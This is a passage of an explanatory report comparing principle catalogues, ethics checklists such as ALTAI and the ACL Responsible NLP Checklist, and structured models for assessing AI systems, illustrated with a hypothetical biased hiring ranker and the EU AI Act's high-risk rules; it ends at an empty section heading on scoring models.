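# Checklists, Principle Lists and Structured Models for Assessing the Ethics of AI Systems

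## What does it mean to assess the ethics of an AI system, and with what tools?

An ethics assessment of an AI system examines whether the system, and the way people use it, meets stated ethical standards such as fairness, privacy or human control. Companies assess products before release, public bodies assess systems before buying them, and journalists and researchers often assess systems already in use. A much-discussed example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites this result as evidence of systemic racial bias. Northpointe, the developer, defended the software by a different standard of fairness,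 with figures showing that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

### The parts of an assessment

An ethics assessment of an AI system has an object, criteria, evidence and a verdict. The object may be a model (the trained component that turns inputs into outputs), a deployed system (the model, the software around it and the people who act on its output), or a whole organisation and its procedures. The choice of object matters because a company with excellent procedures can still run a biased system, and a model that does well in tests can do harm in a setting its builders never considered.

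The criteria are the standards the object should meet. The evidence can be test results, logs, interviews or just the development team's own word. The verdict can be a pass or a fail, a rating, or a list of changes to make. Some tools give no verdict and leave readers to reach their own.

Suppose an employer trains an AI system on its past hiring decisions and uses it to rank job applicants. In one round, 1,200 men and 800 women apply, and the system puts forward 240 of the men and 112 of the women. The selection rates are 20% for men and 14% for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. At the men's rate, the system would have put forward 160 women, 48 more than it did.

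Here the object of assessment is a deployed system. One possible criterion is that equally qualified men and women should have equal chances, and the counts are evidence. Reaching a verdict is harder, because the ratio shows a difference but not its cause. Perhaps more of the women applied for the posts with the fewest vacancies, or the two groups differed in relevant experience. Still, the training data give grounds for suspicion. The system learned to predict whom the employer hired, not who did the job well, so if past recruiters favoured men, it may well have learned that preference. Deleting gender from the data would not necessarily help, because career breaks and first names carry some of the same information.

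### Who carries it out

In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system assesses it, often by having the developers answer questions about their own work. In an audit, someone who can report a failure uses evidence to check a system or organisation against stated criteria. Internal auditors work for the organisation but should not work for the team they are checking. External auditors may be regulators, audit firms, researchers or civil society groups.

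Internal auditors can reach source code and training data early, when changes are easier to make. Outsiders seldom trust their findings, partly because organisations audit in different ways and rarely publish the results, as Verma and colleagues point out. External auditors are more independent but may arrive only after deployment, in which case any harm to people continues until somebody fixes it. The same chapter says external audits produce objective reports, which seems generous. Outsiders have less reason to flatter the system, but they must still choose the criteria for judging it, and the COMPAS dispute was about that choice.

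Auditability is the degree to which someone else can trace and test the claims in an assessment. Verma and colleagues apply the word to the AI system itself, meaning that the data, decisions and processes behind it are available and traceable. Testing an assessment's claims can depend on those records. An auditor could recompute the 0.70 in minutes if the employer kept a record of each applicant's gender and outcome, but could not recover the figure without one. Auditability differs from explainability because an auditor can count whom the ranking model selected without understanding how it works.

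### Three kinds of tool

A principle catalogue is a published list of values that AI systems should respect. One of the best known appears in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. It has seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
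- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Non-discrimination plainly bears on the employer's system. The list contains no rule, however, for deciding whether a ratio of 0.70 breaches it.

A checklist is a fixed set of questions a team answers or actions it ticks off for its system. In 2020, the same expert group turned its seven requirements into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI). One of its fairness questions is whether the team has set up procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. The employer's team could answer yes in good faith because it has such a procedure, even if nobody had yet counted any applicants.

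A structured model explicitly defines the parts of an assessment and the relations between them, so that the result follows from the inputs by stated rules. Scoring models, formal rules and ontologies are all structured models. Scoring models turn answers or observations into ratings and combine the ratings by a stated rule. Formal rules attach a conclusion to a set of conditions. Ontologies are machine-readable definitions of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which provides a common format for describing a use of AI and its risks. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies standard terms drawn from EU law and international standards. One of AIRO's purposes is to help identify systems that fall into the EU AI Act's high-risk category.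 Two people who apply the same rules to the same description of the employer's system will get the same answer, but they might describe the system differently.

Many tools mix these kinds. A questionnaire that produces a score is both a checklist and a scoring model. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports on an advisory note for EU-funded researchers that combines a checklist for reviewers with a four-level rating of the risk to each right. Principles can also be made machine-readable. One of the ontologies that Golpayegani and colleagues review encodes principles from published guidelines so that software can match them with one another.

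### From principles to legal duties

From about 2016 to 2019, most of the effort went into writing principles. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Google issued a list in 2018, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted one in May 2019. By then attention was shifting to how to apply them. The EU guidelines of 2019 came with a pilot version of the checklist that became ALTAI. In the same year, Canada's federal government issued a directive requiring departments to complete a scored questionnaire before automating certain administrative decisions.

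Legislation took longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the chronology in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. The AIRO project ran during this period and had to follow seven versions of the legal text. Machine-readable work like AIRO remains a small part of the field. Golpayegani and colleagues cite a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk and observe that most taxonomies of these risks exist only as text in research papers. Not all governments have moved towards more assessment. In January 2025, as Verma and colleagues note, President Trump signed an executive order revoking US federal AI policies that the administration saw as barriers to innovation.

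### The EU AI Act

The AI Act attaches legal consequences to the results of certain assessments, so all three kinds of tool now have a practical use they lacked in 2019. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

The EU AI Act divides uses of AI into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of banned practices, of which the European Commission currently lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are allowed on the market but are subject to the Act's main obligations. The third level covers systems such as chatbots, whose providers or users must disclose certain information to people. The Act adds no new rules for the rest, which includes spam filters and most of the AI now used in the EU.

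"High-risk" is a legal category in the EU AI Act, not a measurement of how dangerous a particular system is. A system can fall into this category if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which the EU safety laws listed in Annex I require a third-party check. It can also do so if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including education, employment, credit and migration. Classification therefore depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. An employer that builds and runs its own ranking system is both provider and deployer.

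Annex III covers recruitment, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an example very close to the invented case, a tool that scores and ranks candidates by comparing them with job descriptions or historical hiring data. The Commission treats the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. A system that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

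Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use data of adequate quality, keep logs and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. The law's central test is whether they can show that the system conforms to these requirements. Member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess conformity, but according to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the codes that define what these bodies may assess currently cover only biometric systems within Annex III. The provider of a recruitment system like the employer's therefore assesses the system's conformity itself. Verma and colleagues give notified bodies a larger role, describing them as evaluating employment systems as well as biometric ones.

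Certain deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using a high-risk system. In recruitment, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as schools or hospitals. Other private employers do not have to complete one.

None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the main dates as amended:

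| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; AI literacy duties |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI-generated non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
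| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

Under the official text of the amendment, the 2 December 2027 date applies to deployers as well as providers, because the postponed sections of the Act contain the duties of both, including the FRIA. There is also a large exemption for older systems. If the employer puts its ranking system into service before that date and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the high-risk rules will not apply to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Ordinary discrimination law applies to the employer throughout.

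### Four questions for comparing the tools

The first question about any of these tools is what someone outside the team can verify from the record it leaves. A published commitment to fairness, a ticked box and a computed score are all records, but an auditor might not be able to trace each one back to the 352 people the system put forward.

How an assessment tool handles context also matters, because the same software may rank applicants for warehouse shifts in one firm and for medical training in another, with different people at risk and different laws in force. It also matters where judgement enters the assessment. Somebody has to decide whether 0.70 is acceptable, and that decision may be stated openly, built into a threshold that few people read, or left to whoever fills in the form. Finally, it matters whether the assessment changes practice. The employer may retrain, restrict or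 withdraw the system afterwards, or it may change nothing and leave the next 800 women to apply with the same odds.

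## What can a list of principles establish about a system?

Governments and international bodies usually ask an expert committee to write their AI principles, while companies and professional associations draft their own. The writers choose a handful of values and explain each in anything from a phrase to a chapter. A committee may include engineers, lawyers, philosophers and industry representatives, who all have to accept the text. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, who later called the group's guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague".

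### How researchers compared the lists

So many lists of principles appeared between 2016 and 2019 that comparing them became a small research field. The counts from this research describe that period.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) used a table to compare which of about 20 issues 21 guidelines covered. Hagendorff searched Google and several academic databases for guidelines, kept those that seemed relevant to international debate, and left out most national papers and company policies. An issue counted as covered if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, though a brief mention was enough in a very short document. The documents ranged from Microsoft's list, at 75 words, to one from the engineering association IEEE, at more than 108,000.

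A table like this depends on how someone reads the guidelines. Hagendorff writes that none of the 21 guidelines discusses existential threats from AI, but one of them, the Asilomar list, has a principle on those risks.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched more widely. They started from four web pages that collected links to AI principles, ran six search phrases through Google, screened up to 200 results for each, and followed up the references in what they found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two researchers then sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethical principles into 11 groups. The two reviews gave these counts for some of the main principles:

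| Principle | Hagendorff: 21 guidelines | Jobin and colleagues: 84 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 (71%) | 73 (87%) |
| Fairness and justice | 17 (81%) | 68 (81%) |
| Accountability or responsibility | 17 (81%) | 60 (71%) |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 15 (71%) | 60 (71%) |
| Privacy | 17 (81%) | 47 (56%) |
| Sustainability | 15 (71%), counted with well-being and the common good | 14 (17%), counted alone |

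No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The last row shows how much the figures owe to the way researchers group words.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) more than doubled the sample in *Worldwide AI ethics*. They merged two public inventories, searched the web for more, and ended with 200 documents from 37 countries. Each team member coded a share of the documents, and one person then went over them all. They identified 17 groups of principles, and the five most common were much the same as in the earlier reviews. One of the five, reliability and safety, appeared in 78% of the documents. Almost a third of the documents dated from 2018. Nearly all the documents proposed guidance without legal force, and only 2% contained practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for reducing bias in a model.

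Similar principles are common in the academic literature. In *Ethics of AI*, Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021) reviewed 27 research papers and found transparency in 17, privacy in 16, accountability in 15 and fairness in 14. They also found that researchers often named the vagueness of the principles as an obstacle to using them.

Calling this a global consensus would be an overstatement. Jobin and colleagues found no African or South American issuers apart from international organisations, and Corrêa and colleagues, who reviewed more than twice as many documents, found one from Africa. Both teams could read only five languages.

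### Agreement on words, disagreement on meanings

A count of principles shows that writers used a word or a related one. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) searched texts for any word containing "fair" or "secur", so its 521 hits from 29 countries measure vocabulary.

Jobin and colleagues found that issuers who named the same principle often meant different things by it. Under transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, and others wanted to know about a system's limitations or about investments in AI. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Few issuers defined responsibility. Some assigned it to developers and others to institutions or a whole industry, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

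Definitions of fairness varied just as much. Corrêa and colleagues contrast a paper from the Internet Society, which links fairness to social and economic opportunities for all, with principles from New Zealand, under which AI systems should "not unjustly harm" people. An employer could meet the New Zealand standard by treating every applicant properly, while the Internet Society's might also oblige it to think about people who never apply.

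### Why medicine's principles work better

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) notes that the values on which AI ethics was converging closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Medicine has relied on these principles for decades, so the resemblance gave the AI lists some credibility. But Mittelstadt argues that the medical principles work because of the institutions and habits around them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports.

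Doctors may disagree about what health is, but they share the aim of putting the patient's interests first, and fiduciary duties legally oblige them to do so. A software company, by contrast, owes its main duty to its shareholders. In the recruitment case, the employer built the ranking system to serve its own interests, and none of the 2,000 applicants has a professional who is obliged to act for them.

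Doctors also inherit a long record of good practice, much of it written after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history, and they may never learn how their design choices affected people.

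Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into decisions, which AI developers lacked in 2019. Hospital staff usually follow policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have developed and revised over many years, rather than reasoning directly from a principle such as "avoid harm".

The remaining difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas most software engineers do not need a licence, and the worst a professional body can do is expel them. In one experiment, the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on software engineers' decisions.

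A requirement derived from a principle needs its own justification. Philosophers call fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can reasonably hold rival versions of them, and each version leads to different requirements. Suppose every firm in an industry endorses fairness, and an engineer at one of them turns it into a rule that women's selection rate must be at least 90% of men's. Someone still has to defend both the 90% figure and the decision to compare selection rates, because the industry's endorsement of fairness supports neither.

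Mittelstadt concedes that principles have not fully succeeded in medicine either. The comparison with medicine gives good reason to treat a published list as weak evidence of conduct, but it describes conditions that can change, and the legal conditions already have. Mittelstadt wrote that the principles-based approach could count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards the people affected. The EU AI Act provides part of such a framework, but it does not require providers of recruitment systems to put applicants' interests first.

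### Are the lists useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, thinks lists of principles are useless because their terms are so vague that a company can define them to fit a product it has already designed. The paper also argues that developers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry that largely ignores it, and that a company faces no penalty for breaking a principle. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to stop a project.

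Munn also calls the lists a "dangerous distraction" because they take money and effort away from better work. This charge is harder to sustain, since it assumes that the resources would otherwise have gone somewhere more useful and that principles contribute nothing to the alternatives. But Munn recommends auditing as one alternative, and auditors need criteria. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, in the absence of more formal standards, a company's internal auditors use its declared principles as criteria and analyse risks as ways a project could fail to meet them.

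Principles also give people a shared vocabulary. Mittelstadt credits them with this in medicine, where they helped doctors and policymakers name conduct that an older, more paternalistic ethic had let pass. In AI, the OECD keeps a catalogue of tools labelled by the principles they serve, and these common terms allowed Papademas and colleagues to see which principles had few tools. Of the 938 entries they counted in July 2025, the largest number dealt with transparency, followed by fairness and robustness, and very few dealt with environmental sustainability. They did not recheck the OECD's labels.

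Some vagueness is also useful. When two groups differ in how often they have the trait that a system predicts, imperfect predictions cannot satisfy every sensible measure of fairness at once, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both have correct figures about COMPAS and still disagree about whether it was fair. A general principle lets a court and a recruiter choose different measures, and a good guideline can require each of them to state and defend their choice.

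A public commitment also gives critics something to quote. Applicants who learn of the 0.70 can ask the employer what it meant by fairness, and the employer's staff can ask sooner. Hagendorff worries about the opposite effect, that companies use voluntary commitments to persuade legislators that no law is needed.

In the EU, at least, the commitments did not prevent a law. The AI Act's duties on human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness closely match items on the expert group's earlier list. That the list came first does not prove that the principles produced the law, and legislators might have acted sooner without them. Still, the principles supplied much of the law's vocabulary, so calling them "useless" seems too strong.

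### What an auditor can check

Suppose the employer adopts the expert group's seven requirements as company policy. An auditor can check that the policy exists, when the board approved it and whether applicants can read it. The auditor can also record which topics the policy covers, as Hagendorff did for the 21 guidelines. A second auditor would probably record almost the same topics. If the policy had left out privacy, that would be a legitimate finding.

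None of this work involves the ranking system. The auditor can't report that the system breaches the fairness requirement without a way to measure fairness, a threshold for failure, and a list of the evidence the employer must produce, and the seven requirements supply none of these.

If fairness means equal selection rates, the system falls short with its ratio of 0.70. If it means that qualified men and women should have equal chances, the auditor has to find out how many of each were qualified. Suppose 600 men and 280 women met the job's requirements, and the system selected only from them. It then selected 40% of the qualified applicants in each group, so on this reading there is no breach. If 400 women had been qualified, the system would have selected 28% of them against 40% of the qualified men, and the same ratio would be much harder to defend. The employer could look at the figures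 first, choose whichever reading suited it, and still comply with its policy.

Privacy makes the case harder because the employer needs a record of each applicant's sex, both to calculate the ratio and to check whether a correction has worked. But a team that takes privacy seriously collects as little personal data as it can, and sex is an obvious thing to leave off an application form. Jobin and colleagues noticed this conflict more generally. Guideline writers call for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but they also want people to have more control over their data.

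The employer could get round this by guessing applicants' sex from their first names, roughly as Corrêa and colleagues did to estimate the share of women among guideline authors. But they acknowledged that such methods produce errors, and applicants might mind this more than being asked. It would be better to ask applicants to volunteer their sex and to keep the answers from recruiters.

The policy does not require that course or any other. As Mittelstadt points out, there is no universally accepted ranking of principles to use when they conflict. A team could cite privacy to justify refusing to collect the data, or fairness to justify collecting it, and the auditor would have to record either decision as consistent with the policy.

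## How does an ethics checklist work, and what does a completed one prove?

A team that commits to fairness must still work out what to do. A checklist gives the team specific questions about its work, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias or how an applicant can report a problem. Most checklists look alike, but what a completed one proves depends on who answers the questions, what counts as an answer, and who reads the answers afterwards.

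### ALTAI

ALTAI has a section for each of the expert group's seven requirements. The section on fairness has parts on unfair bias, accessibility and involving the people the system affects. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI. Many come in pairs: the team first considers whether a risk exists and then states what it has done about it. In the section on human oversight, for example, the team considers whether users might rely on the system too much, and then whether the team has procedures to prevent this.

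In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a mixed team answer the questions, such as developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the people who will work with the system. The team can leave out questions that seem irrelevant and add its own, so two firms with similar systems may complete different lists.

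The group sets no rule for what counts as an answer. In the web version, users choose from set options or type text, and the software draws a diagram with a score for each requirement and lists recommendations. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) points out that users cannot see how much each answer counts or how the software uses typed text. It also notes that the group tells teams to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights beforehand, yet skipping this step does not lower the score. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team completed the web version for an industrial AI tool and got its lower scores for human oversight and for societal and environmental well-being, but the software made no recommendations on either.

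After testing a draft in 2019, the group shortened the list and cut down on adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways, according to its web page, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. But a team still has to say whether its logging is "adequate" and whether it has a "proper" procedure for results in which the system has low confidence.

The answers are mainly for the team itself, and nobody outside the organisation has to see them. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted the questions to encourage "thoughtful reflection". Its disclaimer says that the members do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

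### A checklist for meetings

Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI systems at 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). They wanted to avoid a mistake made in other fields, where experts had written checklists without involving the people who would use them. Airline pilots, for example, had skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, and so missed critical actions.

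The researchers began with 14 interviews and found that few teams had a formal process for fairness. Engineers dealt with problems when they happened to notice them, and people who raised concerns worried about their careers. One participant described being the "annoying squeaky wheel". Meanwhile, the researchers drafted a checklist from existing ones and earlier research, then took it to two rounds of workshops with 38 people. Participants marked items they wanted to change and items that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

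The final checklist follows the stages of a project, from envisioning a system to launching it and changing it later. Participants felt strongly that it should fit the way they already worked, so the researchers suggested using it at points in each stage when teams already pause. Its items are instructions, whereas most of ALTAI's are questions. At the first stage, the team should "scrutinize" its plans for harm to different groups, such as stereotyping or poorer service, and weigh the harms against the expected benefits. Later, the team defines its own fairness criteria and tests the system against them. The researchers set no thresholds, partly because some participants expected teams to game them.

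The product team answers the checklist, usually led by a product manager who adapts it to the product. A good answer is a discussion that might not otherwise have happened, and it is mostly for the people taking part. One participant suggested that a vice-president also see a red, yellow or green rating for each product manager every quarter. The researchers published before trying the checklist with working teams, so the paper is good evidence of what practitioners want from a checklist but cannot show that this one makes systems fairer.

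### The Responsible NLP Checklist

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, complete a checklist when they submit papers to the field's main conferences. ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review service that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs for these conferences, introduced the checklist in *Arr Changes December* (2021).

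The checklist now has 23 questions, with five parent questions that determine which of the 18 sub-questions apply. One parent question is whether the authors used human annotators or studied human participants. Only authors who did so answer its five sub-questions, which cover matters such as pay, consent and ethics approval. All authors have to answer the two sub-questions on their paper's limitations and risks.

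Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable". ACL Rolling Review requires those who answer "yes" to give the section that contains the information, and those who answer "no" to explain why it is missing or supply it. A "yes" is easier to check than one in ALTAI because a reader can turn to the section. But most of the questions begin "Did you discuss" or "Did you report", so a "yes" is a claim about what the paper contains, and a paper can discuss a serious risk without reducing it.

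Peer reviewers consider the answers as one factor in their evaluation. A "no" is not grounds for rejection, but the organisers reject submissions without review if authors systematically leave out section numbers and explanations, and they can do the same for misleading answers. Since EMNLP 2025, one of the main NLP conferences, the organisers have published the completed forms with accepted papers. They hoped that authors would think more carefully if others could see their answers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

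### What authors wrote on 3,214 forms

The new policy gave researchers a large collection of completed checklists. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (August 2026) reported on 3,214 forms with 73,922 answers from EMNLP 2025's main track and Findings, a second tier for papers whose contribution is usually narrower or less thoroughly tested.

The first method for extracting the answers from the PDFs was only about 75% accurate on 30 papers, because the software misread ticks and lost explanations. In the final method, one program extracted the text, and a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the ticks from an image of the form and put everything into a fixed format. Jinnath and Zhao then checked 71 papers by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items, so extraction mistakes are unlikely to have affected the results much.

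| | Main track | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | 1,809 | 1,405 |
| Answers | 41,607 | 32,315 |
| "Yes" | 57.8% | 55.5% |
| "No" | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| "Not applicable" | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| "No" explanations that were empty or brief | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Forms with a contradiction | 15.5% | 18.1% |

Jinnath and Zhao judged the explanations by length. On the main track, they examined 2,074 "no" answers to sub-questions where authors had answered "yes" to the parent question. Of these, 213 had no explanation and 721 had one of ten words or fewer. Both groups count as failures in the 44.9% figure.

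An empty box clearly breaks the rules, but a short explanation may be all that a question needs. In an appendix, Jinnath and Zhao give "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but at eight words it would count as a failure. They acknowledge that word count is a crude measure of quality. Empty boxes alone make up about 10% of the total, which is a safer estimate of how often authors ignored the instruction.

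A form contains a contradiction if the authors answer "no" to a parent question and "yes" to one of its sub-questions. For example, they might say that they neither used nor created any code, data or models, then say that they documented them. Jinnath and Zhao report in their abstract that 6% of forms contain a contradiction, but their detailed results give 281 of the 1,809 main-track forms, or 15.5%. The higher figure seems better to use because the paper includes the counts behind it. Most of these forms had a contradiction in the section on code, data and models. Contradictions are a better sign of carelessness than short explanations, though an author who ticked the wrong parent box may have answered every sub-question truthfully. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the sub-questions after a "no", which would prevent such contradictions.

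About 53% of authors did not answer "yes" when asked whether they had discussed any potential risks of their work, and Jinnath and Zhao describe them as dismissing the risks, which is probably too harsh. An author can leave risks out of a paper without believing that there are none, and under the official guidance, many papers are expected to be basic research with no particular application. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers to this question on the main track, about 12% of forms, which suggests that most of the 53% chose "not applicable". Even so, 17.1% of the "no" answers came with no explanation, the highest share for any sub-question.

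An auditor would care more about the "yes" answers, but there is less evidence about them. Authors often cited the same few sections for many questions, and the most extreme form had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. The rules allow this, but it makes the answers slow to check. Jinnath and Zhao also found that some authors cited a "Limitations" section as their discussion of risks when it covered only technical details. They built a dataset that links answers to the cited sections, but did not have time to measure how often the sections contained what authors said they did.

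The forms come only from papers accepted at one conference, and some authors may have revised their papers after completing the forms. The forms also describe research papers, and a bad answer can get a paper rejected. A company that assesses its own product has different reasons to be careful or careless, so its share of empty or brief explanations may differ from 45%.

### The incentive to answer "yes"

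An earlier study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), also covered rejected papers. It analysed completed checklists from 10,405 submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist was an older one about reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers could repeat the experiments.

Magnusson and colleagues grouped the submissions by their number of "yes" answers and compared the groups' acceptance rates. Groups with more "yes" answers generally had higher rates, and the number of "yes" answers accounted for about half of the variation between groups (r² = 0.53). Because this figure describes group averages, it does not show how well the forms predict individual decisions.

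Authors who hear of this result have a reason to answer "yes" wherever they can, since reviewers see the answers and a "no" draws their attention to a gap. But the correlation does not show that answering "yes" helps a paper get accepted. Careful researchers probably report more details and also do better work, in which case reviewers would accept more of their papers even without seeing the form.

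Papers whose forms had "yes" in every box support this explanation. Their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below the average for their conference, although the trend would have put them at the top. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked everything to get past the form, and they infer that reviewers judged the paper itself. The incentive may still be real, because authors respond to what they think reviewers want.

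Checks on the answers suggest that authors overstate what they have done. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, where authors said their code was available for 38.8% of submissions. The figure fell to 27.7% after reviewers checked. The difference is not necessarily due to dishonesty, since some of the NLP authors answered "yes" because they planned to release their code on acceptance.

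Self-reporting also makes it hard to tell whether the checklist improved anything. Authors reported including eight of ten kinds of detail at higher rates than researchers had found in 50 papers from 2018. But the researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures rely on what authors said about their own papers.

### The box-ticking objection

Many people who work with checklists worry that teams will complete them just to get them done. Some practitioners in the study by Madaio and colleagues shared this worry. One feared that "highly procedural processes" would produce a procedural understanding of fairness. Another remembered software teams that ticked off a security checklist and wrongly believed they were safe.

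Zhou and Chen (2025) argue in *E-LENS* that most questions in lists such as ALTAI call for a simple yes or no and give developers too little guidance on what to do next. The organisers of the NLP checklist seem aware of this danger, since ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* remind reviewers checking papers for ethical problems that the job is "not just about ticking boxes".

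False confidence is a bigger problem than wasted time. A team that has ticked every box may stop looking for problems, and its managers and customers may stop asking about them, whereas a team that has never assessed its system at least knows that it hasn't.

Designers of checklists reply that the form is meant to start a conversation. Madaio and colleagues modeled theirs on structural engineering checklists, which are used to make sure that the right people have met and discussed risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. They think this approach suits fairness better than a pilot's checklist, which reminds pilots of known steps, because no agreed set of technical steps will make a system fair.

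*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) presents a training framework in which practitioners use a checklist based on ALTAI's seven requirements only to spot issues in a complex project when they do not know where to begin. They work through it in groups, with time for debate, because the framework's designers worry that people will mistake a completed list for compliance.

This is a good reply on behalf of the teams. A junior designer may find it easier to bring up the women applicants if the agenda already has an item on harm to different groups. But this depends on managers allowing time for the discussion, and one participant in the study by Madaio and colleagues said, "I get paid to go fast."

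The reply is much less help to an auditor, who needs a record that someone else can test. A team could write "yes" after arguing for two hours about whether equal selection rates are the right aim, or after ten seconds, and the form would look the same. The auditor also needs some answers to count as failures. Madaio and colleagues left out thresholds to discourage gaming, and ALTAI's questions on bias have none either, so a team can report a bad result without failing.

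Scrutiny can also discourage candour, because people discuss their doubts more freely if nobody will use their words against them. If a regulator or a customer is going to read the form, the team has a reason to write less, and its lawyers may want to approve the wording. The organisers of the NLP checklist try to get both candour and scrutiny by publishing the answers and telling reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but an employer that expects a discrimination claim can't count on such leniency.

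### "Have you tested for bias?"

Suppose the employer's team has this question on its checklist, and someone compares the selection rates of women and men and finds a ratio of 0.70. The team can truthfully answer "yes". It could also do so if the ratio were 1.00 or 0.30, because the question is only whether the test took place.

A "yes" is evidence of a fair system only if teams with fair systems give that answer more often than teams with unfair ones. They probably do to some extent, since a team that tests its system can correct the problems it finds. But an auditor cannot tell from a "yes" whether this team corrected anything.

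ALTAI's own questions go further. The employer's team would have to say whether its definition of fairness is a common one, whether it considered others, whether it consulted the affected communities, and whether it has a way to measure fairness as it defines it. Answering these questions would be worthwhile, since the team might realise that it had never spoken to any applicants, or that it had chosen equal selection rates because they were easy to calculate. But the team could truthfully answer "yes" to all four questions without changing the ratio.

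With the checklist from Madaio and colleagues, the team would define its fairness criteria first and test the system against them later. If the team had set a minimum ratio of 0.90, a ratio of 0.70 would fail its own standard, and an auditor could report the failure. But the team chooses the minimum, and 0.70 would have passed if it had chosen 0.60.

The most useful feature for an auditor is the NLP checklist's rule that a "yes" must come with a reference. The rule would require the employer's team to cite its test report, so an auditor could compare the counts in the report with the hiring records.

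A better question would also require the team to report each group's selection rate, the dates it covers, where the data are, and what the team did about the difference. The team could not answer in one word, and someone with access to the records could disprove false figures. The team would still have to decide whether 0.70 was acceptable, without any guidance from the form.

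## How do scoring models turn answers into a rating?

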